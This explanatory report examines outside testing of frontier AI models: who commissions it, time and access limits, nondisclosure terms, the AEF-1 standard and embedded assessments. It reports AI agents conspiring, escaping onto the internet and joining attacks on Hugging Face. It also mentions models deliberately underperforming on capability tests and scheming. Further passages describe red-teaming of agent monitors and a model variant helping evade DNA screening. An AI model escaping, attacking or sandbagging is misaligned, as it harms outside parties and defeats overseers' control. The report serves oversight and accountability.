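# External adversarial testing of AI systems and whether developers and regulators accept its findings

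## Kinds of outside testing and what accepting a finding means

METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol and published an account of the work in June (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before publication.

In external testing, people the developer does not employ test its AI systems or review the evidence it has gathered about them. They often look for serious dangers, such as a model that helps with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks, or one that works against the people in charge of it. Developers also test their own systems, but they have a reason to judge them leniently, and their staff cannot know everything. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, estimated that about a billion people use general-purpose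 AI, in so many languages that internal teams probably lack a fluent speaker of each.

An outside finding changes little by itself. Readers of METR's post have to decide how much to discount it because of the non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has to decide whether to change anything, and a government may have to decide whether it can use the result. These decisions may depend on who arranged the test.

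Six testers come up often:

- METR lives on donations and measures what AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) can do, and whether their developers might lose control of them.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) describes as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals the developers did not intend.
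- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models, some of them before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its American counterpart.
- SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation whose Virology Capabilities Test measures how much a model knows about work with viruses.
- Redwood Research is a safety research group that has reviewed developers' evidence and, by its own account, depends little on official relations with them.

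### Red-teaming, capability evaluation, methodology review and audit

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail, as an attacker would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) relays the suggestion that the idea goes back to the thirteenth-century Catholic Church, whose "Devil's Advocate" interrogated nominees for sainthood. Someone who red-teams a chatbot might reword a forbidden request, or lead the model towards it over a long conversation. OpenAI has brought in outsiders for such work since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). More recently, David Rein of METR red-teamed the monitors at Anthropic.

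A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, whether or not anybody is trying to misuse it. METR gives models software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which the model fails half the time. It began such a measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's virology test is also a capability evaluation. Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, can distort the results, because a model that refuses to answer virology questions scores badly even if it knows the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company therefore let outside testers in biology and cybersecurity try its models both with and without safeguards.

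In a methodology review, outsiders check how the developer ran its own tests without repeating them. OpenAI arranged one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI was worried that a malicious user would retrain it to help with biological or computer attacks, so it retrained the model that way itself to see how bad the worst case might be. Few organisations outside the big laboratories have the machines and skill to do the same, so OpenAI spent several weeks sending its methods and results to outside reviewers and collecting their recommendations. It recorded which ones it adopted. This kind of review will miss mistakes that show up only when somebody runs the test.

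An audit is wider and covers the whole company, including how it guards its models and who decides that one is safe enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, places the best of current practice at the lowest level, and says that the top two are not yet feasible.

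The nearest thing to an audit in that fuller sense is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access to some internal systems and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach because testers used to see only the finished model, shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. Embedded work is not always an audit, however. The six weeks on site described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded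 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are a methodology review with better access, covering the company's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

Few people use these words so strictly. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed cases and research papers and concluded that the precise meaning of AI red-teaming was unclear. A speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* complained that people use "red teaming", "auditing" and "evaluation" sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for wildly different activities. OpenAI's categories have also changed. In October 2024, its red-teaming lead listed red-teaming as one of three forms of outside evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). By November 2025, the company's three forms were independent evaluation, methodology review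 and probing by subject experts, with red-teaming as a separate effort.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

"Adversarial" can describe the method of attacking a system or a relationship in which the tester's interests oppose the developer's. Testing is often adversarial in only one of these senses.

An adversarial test is different from an adversarial relationship with the developer. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's own red team attacked more than 100 of the company's AI products, trying to imitate real attacks on complete systems. The method was highly adversarial even though Microsoft employed the attackers, and a friendly contractor can attack just as hard. Mother Jones' parent company, by contrast, has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's article *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) involved no attack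 on a model. It criticizes the published terms of the embedded assessments as inadequate.

Adversarial testers can have a friendly relationship with the developer. The 2023 American executive order that defined AI red-teaming, since rescinded, described the work as often taking place "in collaboration with developers of AI". A company can therefore truthfully announce that its model has been through adversarial testing without revealing whether the testers had any reason to hold back bad news. Hostile testers, such as critics or competitors, may have a reason to exaggerate.

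### Who arranges the test

What matters for the relationship is mostly who sets the terms. In a commissioned test an interested party does, usually the developer, whether or not money changes hands. (METR takes none from AI companies, though it does use free computing credit from them.) A neutral test comes from a body that no interested party chooses, pays or can dismiss. An unsolicited test is one the developer did not ask for and does not control. Real cases fit these definitions unevenly:

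| Kind | Example | Clear or mixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Clear: OpenAI supplied the model and had to approve the text |
| Neutral | UK AISI's tests of models before release | Mixed: the state pays, but the developer agrees to hand over the model |
| Unsolicited | CAISI's evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer | Clear as to control, though the US government has a stake in the rivalry with China |
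| Between commissioned and unsolicited | OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models | Mixed: competitors, working by agreement |

VentureBeat reported on the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Each firm had a commercial motive to find fault with the other and had to expect the same in return.

UK AISI is the hardest to classify, and experts disagree about where it belongs. Longpre calls it a "second party", like OpenAI's own network of red-teamers, and so not fully independent. Brundage and colleagues cite its pre-release tests as evidence of what third-party assessment can achieve. Longpre's label seems better for tests before release, because a company that dislikes the institute can decline to give it the model. The label fits poorly when the institute tests a model that is already public.

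The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree. It depends on whether the developer controls which systems the testers examine, what they may ask about them, and how much of the result is published. By this standard, METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol was only partly independent. METR used its own tasks, but OpenAI provided the versions of the model and had approval over the post. Mother Jones makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's embedded assessors, some of whom may speak only to staff the company has picked.

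### What the test is for

A finding can also meet resistance because of its function. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, sorts outside assessments by three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation (Frontier Model Forum, 2025).

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. In confirmation, outsiders examine the developer's own case for that claim. They might rerun the company's tests, check whether the questions cover the real obstacles in a laboratory or only textbook microbiology, or look for gaps in the argument from the scores to the conclusion. In robustness testing, outsiders use their own methods to see whether the conclusion holds. For example, SecureBio could run its own virology test on the model, or attackers could try to get round the refusals. In supplementation, outsiders provide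 expertise the company lacks rather than check a claim. For example, a company with no virologist might hire one to write the questions.

The Frontier Model Forum wrote this scheme from the developer's point of view. Developers engage assessors when, and in as much depth as, they judge useful, so uninvited tests don't fit easily into it. The functions still suggest where disputes will start. A company can hardly object to its own test if an outsider repeats it and gets a worse result, but if the outsider used a different method, the company can say, sometimes correctly, that the method was wrong.

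In notes on third-party risk assessment posted on the web forum LessWrong, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. Generating a fact means finding out something new, for instance by running a model through dangerous tasks or getting past a monitor. Analysing evidence means judging what existing facts imply about risk. His examples of generating facts are METR's and UK AISI's dangerous-capability tests, Apollo's scheming tests and CAISI's work on DeepSeek. His examples of analysing evidence are METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, and Redwood's review of how OpenAI trains its models' written reasoning.

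He finds it odd that so many proposals, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, combine the two. They require different skills, since being good at breaking into networks doesn't make someone good at assessing a company's whole safety case. He also suspects that in the most dangerous period outsiders should produce only a small part of the relevant facts, and companies should report the rest. An analyst would then be several steps removed from whoever established any particular fact.

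The Forum counts both replication and methodology review as confirmation, but this division separates them because replication generates facts and methodology review analyses evidence. The difference affects whether a finding is believed, since the two kinds of finding fail in different ways. A sceptic with access to the model can rerun a test, but disputing an analysis means disputing the analyst's judgement. If the analyst worked from the company's figures, any error in them has also passed into the conclusion.

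### Four levels of acceptance

"The company accepted the finding" can mean that the company acknowledged the finding, agreed that it was true, changed something because of it, or relied on it in a decision. A hypothetical case shows how these meanings differ.

An outside tester might report that a chatbot explained how to disable the alarm on a hospital's drug storeroom in 30 of 100 attempts when the user wrote in Welsh, although it should have refused. The company acknowledges the report if it replies to the tester or mentions the report in its system card, the document that developers publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. It agrees if its engineers try the Welsh prompts and conclude that the tester is right. It changes something if it trains the model to refuse in Welsh. It relies on the finding if it delays the launch because of it.

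Suppose the engineers try the prompts and conclude that the tester is wrong. They say the instructions are nonsense and would not disable any alarm, so the count of 30 means nothing. But a newspaper has the story and a filter takes an afternoon to build, so the company blocks the topic in Welsh. The company has reached the third level without the second, and an observer who sees only the new filter will probably assume the company agrees with the finding.

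Other combinations are possible. A company can agree that a flaw is real but not fix it because it looks minor. It can rely on a tester's report of no serious flaws to go ahead with a release, without changing anything. A regulator might open an inquiry because of a finding before forming a view on whether it is true.

The levels also differ in what outsiders can see. Outsiders can see evidence of replies and fixes, but they mostly have to infer belief from that evidence. Brundage and colleagues write that UK AISI and CAISI found problems which developers then dealt with before release. This is evidence of change, but it doesn't by itself show that the findings caused the fixes, since developers may already have planned them.

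Reaching any of the four levels does not make a finding correct. A developer may reject a true finding because it distrusts the tester or because the tester cannot show the evidence. People may also believe a false finding. A mistaken report of no problems is especially likely to be believed, because the company that receives it has no wish to dispute it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that expert attackers can miss a vulnerability.

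When people at a company reject a finding, outsiders sometimes still cannot tell whether it was correct. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI companies on safety, at first gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it. According to Shlegeris, some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that this made the ratings less credible to them. They may have known that Google's security was better than the mark implied. Readers outside the company had no way to check, and they could not tell from the mark whether the security was bad or merely undisclosed.

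## Who chooses the testers, who pays them and how long they get

Before a commissioned test produces any findings, the developer has chosen the tester, decided what the test will cover, offered the tester compensation and set the dates. Any of these decisions can change the result, even if nobody at the company edits the report.

### From selection to deadline

Developers can choose their testers because few rules require them to have any. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law requires outside evaluation, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it to large developers. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the EU's code of practice requires independent assessment in some situations, but companies decide whether to sign the code. Under the procedure in the Frontier Model Forum's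 *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), the company's own staff assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and outsiders can join either stage where appropriate.

The choice of tester largely determines what kinds of flaws can be found. SecureBio's specialists know about viruses, so a company that invites only SecureBio will learn nothing about whether its chatbot feeds a lonely teenager's delusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people and could protect AI companies more than the public. A developer can also decline to invite a tester back without giving a reason, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was punishing the tester or had simply changed its plans.

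The developer sets the question but usually leaves the method to the testers. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability. SecureBio writes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model but that SecureBio kept control of its methodology.

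The developer has much more say over which version of the model the tester sees. Companies train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A tester may get the model with all, some or none of these protections, and each version gives a different result. SecureBio had several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. It based its summary mainly on the one that was, in its words, "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so it relied on OpenAI's word that this version represented what the public would use.

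External testers sometimes cannot properly examine the final version of a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. UK AISI could not properly run the tests that would have verified the final configuration, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

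OpenAI offers all its assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as help with the cost of using its models, such as credits. It says that payment never depends on the results and that some assessors decline the offer. Credits are valuable because a tester may need to run a large model through the same long tasks many times. A group with few credits will run fewer attempts and get less certain results. A fee that stays the same whatever the tester finds removes the most direct incentive to please the developer, but the developer still decides whether to offer the tester more paid work.

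Finally, the developer decides when testers get access and when the model is released, so it controls how long they have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. This leaves testers less time to investigate strange results and the developer less time to fix the problems they find. Hurried testers might exaggerate a danger by mistake, but they probably miss problems more often, which favours the developer.

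Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If testers refused bad terms, they would have no report, and the model would be released anyway.

### Money, access, repeat business and personal ties

Koivula and Tlaie argue that many assessors are so small that they can easily become financially dependent on the companies whose products they assess. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money for other assessments, and promises to disclose in each public report whether it received funding.

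SecureBio also has other customers, which should make it easier to turn a developer down. Its AI team tripled in 2025, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). That August it won an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, which houses CAISI, to assess chemical and biological capabilities. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA* lists a ceiling of $3 million and $331,800 committed so far. The department places orders as it needs them, so SecureBio may not receive the full $3 million.

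SecureBio belongs to a consortium, led by the safety organisation FAR.AI, that won a European Commission contract. The consortium will spend three years monitoring how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio's work includes fitting its virology test into the Commission's own assessments.

METR accepts free computing but no payment from AI companies or their employees. It still depends on the companies for access, since only OpenAI, for example, can supply an unreleased OpenAI model. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR lists its work with nonpublic models and its free use of companies' products, and concludes that this "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It adds that it has autonomy over its research methods. Even with that autonomy, a group that wants to examine the next model may be careful about the tone of its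 report.

Repeat business, meaning income from the next contract or from other work for the same client, is a separate matter from access, though the two can overlap. SecureBio ended its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol by thanking OpenAI's staff for the opportunity and looking forward to "further engagement with frontier model firms". That is ordinary politeness, but it is also what a supplier writes to a customer, and OpenAI calls assessors "Supplier" in its published contract excerpts.

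The same summary reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts in a test that SecureBio ran after the model's limited release, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. This result was published despite being unflattering to OpenAI and despite the tester's hope of more work. But it is weak evidence that other findings were reported as fully, because readers can't see what a tester softened or chose not to pursue.

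The problem is greater in Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. In mid-September 2026, the companies announced what they called the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with access for Accenture's evaluators similar to that of employees. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to large companies, so an alarming assessment could hurt sales that Accenture is trying to make.

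Neither company mentioned this potential conflict in its press release, according to NPR. When NPR asked for comment, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond. Anthropic has said that long-term funding for such assessments should come from a common pool or from governments, which suggests that it sees the weakness of paying its own assessor.

There is no public evidence that the sales work has influenced Accenture's evaluators. The worry comes from the precedent of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Andersen also earned millions from consulting for Enron and ignored signs of fraud. The comparison fits Accenture better than SecureBio or METR, because Andersen too had a second line of business with the company it was supposed to check.

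Personal and career ties are harder to count. METR disclosed in an evaluation report that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories, and that some people who worked on the evaluation are close to employees of AI companies. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for weighing the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

Bak-Coleman (2026) reports in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one person working on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Another researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and was then credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, among others. Koivula and Tlaie add that former employees of AI companies may hold shares that they cannot yet sell. Someone who moves to an evaluator on an ordinary salary could therefore still lose a lot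 of money if a report damages their former employer.

Some ties between testers and developers are unavoidable. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, said that people with the right expertise will probably have met through work. Excluding everyone with a friend at a big laboratory might leave nobody who knows how to test its models. But an evaluator can take staff off a project if they have a friend at the company being assessed, and can bar staff from discussing jobs with a company while they assess it.

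### The AEF-1 standard

In the AI Evaluator Forum, several testing groups have tried to agree on the terms they should insist on. The result is AEF-1, a document of about 19 pages on the minimum conditions for an independent evaluation, with a checklist that testers fill in. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. SecureBio, which helped to write it, explains how it applies the standard under five heads:

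- Access and resources. The tester needs enough of both to do the work. SecureBio requests versions close to the one the public will get and versions without safeguards, and states in its public report if the access was inadequate. AEF-1 also contains a figure for time: an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.
- Conflicts of interest. Section 2.2 requires that the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly, with specific questions about matters such as shareholdings and whether any staff on the project also work for the developer or its direct competitors. SecureBio refuses any funding that depends on its results.
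- Analytic autonomy. The tester decides on the methods. SecureBio also controls the analysis and the writing of its public reports.
- Transparent methods and results. Readers should get enough detail to interpret the scores, including which versions the tester had and for how long.
- Sensitive information. The tester may withhold dangerous details or protected business information. SecureBio gives developers no authority to remove results merely because they are unfavourable.

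Much of the standard relies on disclosure. An evaluator with six days and one with six weeks can both fill in the form, and readers can judge the difference. Groups with little power to demand better terms can therefore use the standard, but it won't stop a poor test from going ahead.

Bak-Coleman thinks that even the disclosures are too weak. The employment question covers only people who *simultaneously* work for the developer, so a recent employee, a former consultant or someone with a job offer can truthfully be recorded as "No". Scientific journals require more, and *PNAS* treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment for the METR evaluator who was talking to Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source for those talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR did tell its readers, but a less scrupulous evaluator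 could have given the same answer without mentioning them.

He also points out that Section 2.2 bars the developer whose system is being tested from controlling the assessor, but does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let it continue the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The risk is that Goodfire might be too harsh on OpenAI, and OpenAI could cite that risk to dismiss a bad result. American heart associations address a similar problem in their medical guidelines by letting panel members with ties to a competing drug company join the discussion but not vote.

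His complaints about future access and donors are more serious. AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from withholding its next model from a critical tester, because a form that the tester fills in cannot bind the developer. AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. This matters for groups that depend on philanthropy, since some of the fortunes behind AI safety research have links to the industry. Tighter wording could fix the donor gap fairly easily.

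The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for stronger terms for outsiders who work inside companies. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared on 18 September, within days of the Accenture announcement, and has more than 100 signatories. They want embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer, which on its face would exclude Accenture. They also want protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. The conditions seem sensible, but some of the signatories also have an interest in the outcome. They work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which in a sense compete with Accenture for this kind of role, although they signed in a personal capacity.

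### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, according to NPR, which read the disclosure. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received four business days, or six calendar days including a weekend.

Four days is a fifth of the 20 that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. The lost day matters less than the original agreement, since even the full five days would have been only a quarter. The disclosure does not establish why the window was so short or what SecureBio would have found with more time. But readers can see from it that the report may omit a danger because nobody had time to look for it, which they probably would not have known without the checklist.

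SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) allows a rough comparison with its later test of the next version of the model. SecureBio got access on Monday 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on Friday 30 October, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later. SecureBio had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, nearly four times as many as in the earlier test, but only six with the updated launch candidates.

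During the first week SecureBio tested a version with the biology classifiers switched off. It asked the model for help in getting round the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. The model refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release versions had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request, and SecureBio confirmed it. (The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout.)

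So five days were enough to find a serious weakness, at least for a team that had its tests ready and knew from earlier models what to expect. The later days gave OpenAI time to change the model and SecureBio time to test the change. With a window as short as the one for GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio might have found the same weakness but would have had almost no chance to test a fix.

### Security, expertise and release dates

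Developers have good reasons to choose their own testers and limit their access. The most serious is security, because a model that may be capable of major cyberattacks shouldn't be given to anyone who asks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was able to find unknown flaws in secure systems and attack well-defended targets with little human help. The company had paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and it planned to give outside testers guidance and protective measures of their own.

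Security concerns are a much better reason to vet testers than to rush them. If OpenAI trusts a group with a model, it has little reason to trust that group less two weeks later. Each extra day adds some risk of a leak or an accident, but OpenAI's own staff are also using the model during that time. Security procedures may even be a reason to allow more time, since testers have to set up the protected environment before they can start.

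The same names keep appearing because expertise is scarce, as Freedman's few dozen organisations suggest, and some tests need equipment that only the big laboratories have. But a government or an industry body could choose from the same testers instead of the developer. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, also told NPR that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can act as evaluators, so there may be more candidates than the companies' choices suggest. Scarcity does not justify short notice either, because a small team that several developers want at once needs more warning than a large one.

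The release schedule is the hardest of these reasons to dismiss. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so test results for an October version may not apply to the November one. Waiting 20 business days after the last change would add four weeks to every release, and the wait might have to start again after any serious fix. Few companies would accept that delay while their competitors released without it.

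But testers can do some of their work before the final version is ready. Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra began with early variants and continued with launch candidates, and the most important finding came from an early variant. OpenAI could perhaps have done something similar for GPT-6 Astra. By 10 August, more than three weeks before the release began on 3 September, it had said it would ask government agencies and independent groups to test the model's cyber capabilities before deployment. That plan did not cover biology, and OpenAI may not have had a version worth giving to SecureBio until late August. If it did have one earlier, it could have given SecureBio more than five days.

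A developer can also postpone the launch. Kokotajlo doubts that testers will get such concessions by asking, and wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

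## What testers may see and what they may publish

A tester with plenty of time may still be unable to publish what it finds. Developers show testers confidential models and records on condition that the testers keep some things secret. When a report mentions no problems, readers cannot always tell whether the tester found none or had to leave them out.

### Pre-release contracts

By default, OpenAI gives testers models that it intends for the public or considers ready for release, but it can provide more access if a test needs it. For GPT-5, it supplied early versions of the model and some of its own test results. It also let several organisations read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may be the only sign that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

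In return, testers sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI published excerpts from these agreements in November 2025 and called them illustrative, so the same terms may not bind every tester. The wording of an agreement affects what readers can conclude when a tester says nothing.

The publication clause lets testers use their work in non-commercial research, provided that they reveal no confidential information and that OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt doesn't limit refusals to those grounds, so under its wording the company could also refuse because a result was embarrassing. This doesn't show that OpenAI has ever done so, but outsiders would not see a refusal. A tester that publishes nothing may have found nothing, run out of time to write up the work, decided not to annoy OpenAI, or asked for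 approval and not received it.

The confidentiality clause covers OpenAI's technology and business, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester bound by it could not freely say that the agreement had stopped it from publishing, so a report that mentions no restrictions is poor evidence that there were none. OpenAI does let some testers describe their terms, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Information that becomes public through no fault of the tester also stops being confidential, so OpenAI made these terms easier to discuss when it published them.

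The rule on unreleased models is less obvious and probably matters more. Results from a "Non-Public Model" are confidential, and that term includes every version OpenAI has not released by the time the tester wants to publish. Suppose a tester finds in August that an early version of a chatbot gives dangerous advice about poisons, and OpenAI retrains the model and releases the corrected version in September. The August results are still confidential in October because OpenAI never released the version that was tested. They would also stay confidential if OpenAI cancelled the model.

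Without OpenAI's permission, testers can't tell the public about problems that the company fixed before launch, so readers can learn almost nothing from their silence about early versions. This restriction can also hurt OpenAI, because a serious flaw that a tester found and the company fixed is good evidence that the testing works. OpenAI sometimes gives permission. For example, it allowed SecureBio to report the DNA-screening weakness in an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that the public never used.

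Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, ends most confidentiality obligations after two years but protects trade secrets for longer. It also exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions of the model. A tester under these terms could repeat its test after the launch and publish the result, so the contract is a weaker explanation for its silence about a model that has been public for months. The two-year limit is less useful to testers, because the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

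### System cards and full reports

The public may learn of a finding from a system card written by the developer, a report by the tester, or both. OpenAI states in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it has the final say on the card's content and that testers need its approval to publish pre-release results.

A tester that publishes its own report can choose what to emphasize and include more detail. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) reports that when OpenAI launched its model o1, Apollo supplemented the system card with a paper containing "detailed explanations and additional results" that the card did not include.

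Missing detail can change what a finding means. A system card might truthfully report that testers saw no sign of deception, while their full report explains that they had three days and one version of the model. OpenAI reviews and approves the full report, so it isn't free of the company's influence either. But without it, readers have to rely on the company's summary of the testers' work and can't tell what that summary left out.

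### Showing the evidence or only the conclusion

Testers often learn things that they cannot publish. Buck Shlegeris describes two ways of handling this. Testers can argue only from facts that their audience already has or is cleared to know, or they can examine private evidence and publish only their conclusions. He calls the second approach "evidence-laundering", although he means nothing negative by the term and expects to change it.

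His test is whether the conclusion relies on facts that the report does not state. Suppose METR reports that a model completed 40 of 100 tasks. Readers can't check the number, but they only need to believe that METR isn't lying about it. If METR instead reported that it had looked at private evidence and things seemed fine, readers would also have to trust its judgement, and they couldn't spot a mistake in its reasoning.

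A company may want to hide its code or training methods. Testers may also want to hide their own material, and Shlegeris gives the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI as an example. Testers have a reason to keep such tests secret, since a developer that got the questions could train its next model on the answers.

A company will probably show an outside tester much more if it knows the material won't be published. Readers may therefore have to choose between a well-informed conclusion they can't check and an argument laid out in full by someone who saw less.

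For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how well the companies control their AI agents. METR asked whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside a company, and divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. It also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work.

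METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public evidence could go into the public report, but according to METR they "had no editorial control". This is better for readers than the approval clause in OpenAI's contracts, because a company cannot ask for softer wording. A company still has some influence, because if it keeps the evidence for a claim out of the public report, METR has to make the claim with less support or drop it.

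METR also reported some facts without saying which company they applied to. Shlegeris considers this only slight laundering, and readers can still follow the argument. But if a report stated that one of four companies left some agents unmonitored at weekends (an invented example), each company could let the public assume it was one of the others. The company at fault could learn of the problem from its private report, but a customer choosing between the four couldn't tell which one it was.

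Shlegeris says the Frontier Risk Report is deliberately very hard to use for comparing companies. He thinks comparisons help if the aim is to press companies to behave better, but they also give a company more to lose by sharing its secrets. Four competitors might well have refused to open their records for a ranking. METR's choice seems right for learning how dangerous the industry is as a whole, but it makes the report little use to someone who has to decide about one company.

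METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that, for risks from models with unintended aims, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than assessing one model when it is released to the public. Outsiders who assess a whole company need to see much of what happens inside it.

### The pledge of "employee-like" access

An accident in the summer of 2026 made the case for inside access more urgent. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents conspired and escaped onto the open internet, where roughly 700 of them took part in attacks on the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and a contractor from Redwood Research investigate. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

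Apollo Research argued in September that a test of the finished model could not have detected this. Many risks also depend on what surrounds the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of it and how staff respond when they see something worrying. Apollo concluded that evaluators need "employee-equivalent access".

Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and has since taken in evaluators from Accenture and METR. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story published by Boise State Public Radio, quotes the promise as "employee-like access" to internal systems.

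Comparing an evaluator's access to an employee's is vague. An engineer at a large company can usually talk to any colleague and search many internal messages, but may have no right to open another team's files. An evaluator could have more access than most employees in one respect and much less in another.

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The review ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and talked to some of the technical staff. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring.

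METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information before publication, and the two groups had no independent right to disclose what it removed. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, they also said the pilot was not meant to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent to the public.

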